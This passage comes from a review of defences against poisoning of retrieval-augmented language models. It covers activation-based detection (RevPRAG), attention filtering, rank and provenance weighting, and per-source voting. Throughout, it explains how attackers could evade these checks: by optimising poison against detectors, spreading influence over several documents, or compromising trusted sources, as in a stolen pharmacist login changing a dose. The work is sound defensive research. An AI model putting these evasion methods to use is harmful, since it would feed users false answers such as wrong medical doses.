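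*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that checks the answer instead of the documents. It records the generator's activations, the internal values in each layer, at the last token before the answer begins. A neural network trained on correct and poisoned answers compares these values with 100 labelled examples and copies the label of the nearest one. On Natural Questions, the detector caught 98% to 99% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.6% to 1.9% of correct ones, depending on the generator.

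These rates were measured on PoisonedRAG passages, not on poison written to produce the activations of a correct answer. The classifier may also be responding to a conflict between the documents and what the model learned in training. Testing it on true documents about recent changes, such as a new chief executive, would show whether it flags those too.

### Whether influence is harder to hide than distance

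Choudhary and colleagues believe that the trade-off between stealth and effect is fundamental. An attacker can lower a document's distance score without weakening the attack, but reducing the document's influence on the answer works against the attack's purpose. They report that deleting the words that drew the most attention also made the false answer less likely. The "A or B" attack on ReliabilityRAG became less effective for a similar reason.

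The opposing view is that an attacker can compute and optimise attention, token probabilities and activations too. Choudhary and colleagues do not claim that attention measures what causes an answer, and their adaptive attacks sometimes lowered attention while keeping the false answer. The total variation limit also applies to these signals. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether an attack could influence the answer in a way that no efficient detector can find.

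The trade-off seems to exist only where honest documents contradict the poison. If a planted leaflet is the only retrieved document that gives a dose, it needs no more influence than a genuine leaflet would have in its place. The attention filter could remove either one, which is why it requires at least two honest documents to support the correct answer. An attacker who controls most of the retrieved set can also spread the influence over several documents. The vote depends on the same honest documents, but an attacker cannot give a poisoned document more than one vote by optimising it.

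### Where a document came from

An attacker who rewrites a document can change its embedding, its token probabilities and its effect on the generator, but not its provenance, which covers who wrote it, where it appeared and how it entered the collection. The leaflet with the wrong dose may look normal in every other respect, but the hospital's records could show that no pharmacist uploaded it.

ReliabilityRAG uses search rank as a substitute for provenance. Shen and colleagues reason that the top ranks are the hardest for attackers to reach, because search engines have spent more than two decades resisting manipulation. In one test with 50 documents, attack success fell from about 22% when the poisoned document ranked first to about 1% when it ranked last. At the top rank, the attack worked better against ReliabilityRAG than against RobustRAG, because ReliabilityRAG gives that rank the most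 weight. Xiang and colleagues chose not to use ranks or timestamps, since attackers can manipulate both.

A document's rank is evidence of its reliability only if the ranking reflects its source. An embedding retriever ranks documents by similarity to the query, which a poisoning attack tries to raise. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, a separate model re-ordered the search results by their text. The researchers then placed the poison at a chosen rank, so the tests don't show how high it would have ranked by itself. Choudhary and colleagues found that re-ranking models consistently give poisoned passages high scores because the passages contain a clear answer.

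For academic collections, Shen and colleagues suggest using citation counts, an author's reputation and the place of publication, which would be closer to true provenance. But giving trusted sources more weight also increases the damage if one is compromised. Shen and colleagues' sampling method needs more than half of its two-document samples to be free of poison. If poisoned documents carry a share η of the total weight, a sample is clean with probability (1 − η)², so η has to stay below about 29%. With equal weights, four poisoned documents among 50 carry 8%. With the weights from their tests, the four highest-ranked documents carry about 35%, so the guarantee would no longer hold if a compromised source supplied all four.

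A defender could instead group documents by source and take one answer from each group. RobustRAG's guarantee already works for groups of documents, so it would then hold up to a certain number of compromised sources. Five planted documents from one website would count as one vote. They could still push legitimate documents out of the retrieved set, and an attacker can set up several websites.

Provenance is also only as reliable as the records and accounts behind it. Knowing that a page came from Wikipedia gives little information about who last edited it. If an attacker steals a pharmacist's password and changes the dose in the hospital's original leaflet, the log will show a trusted author. Any departments that copy the leaflet will repeat the false dose, and a vote among their copies will favor it.
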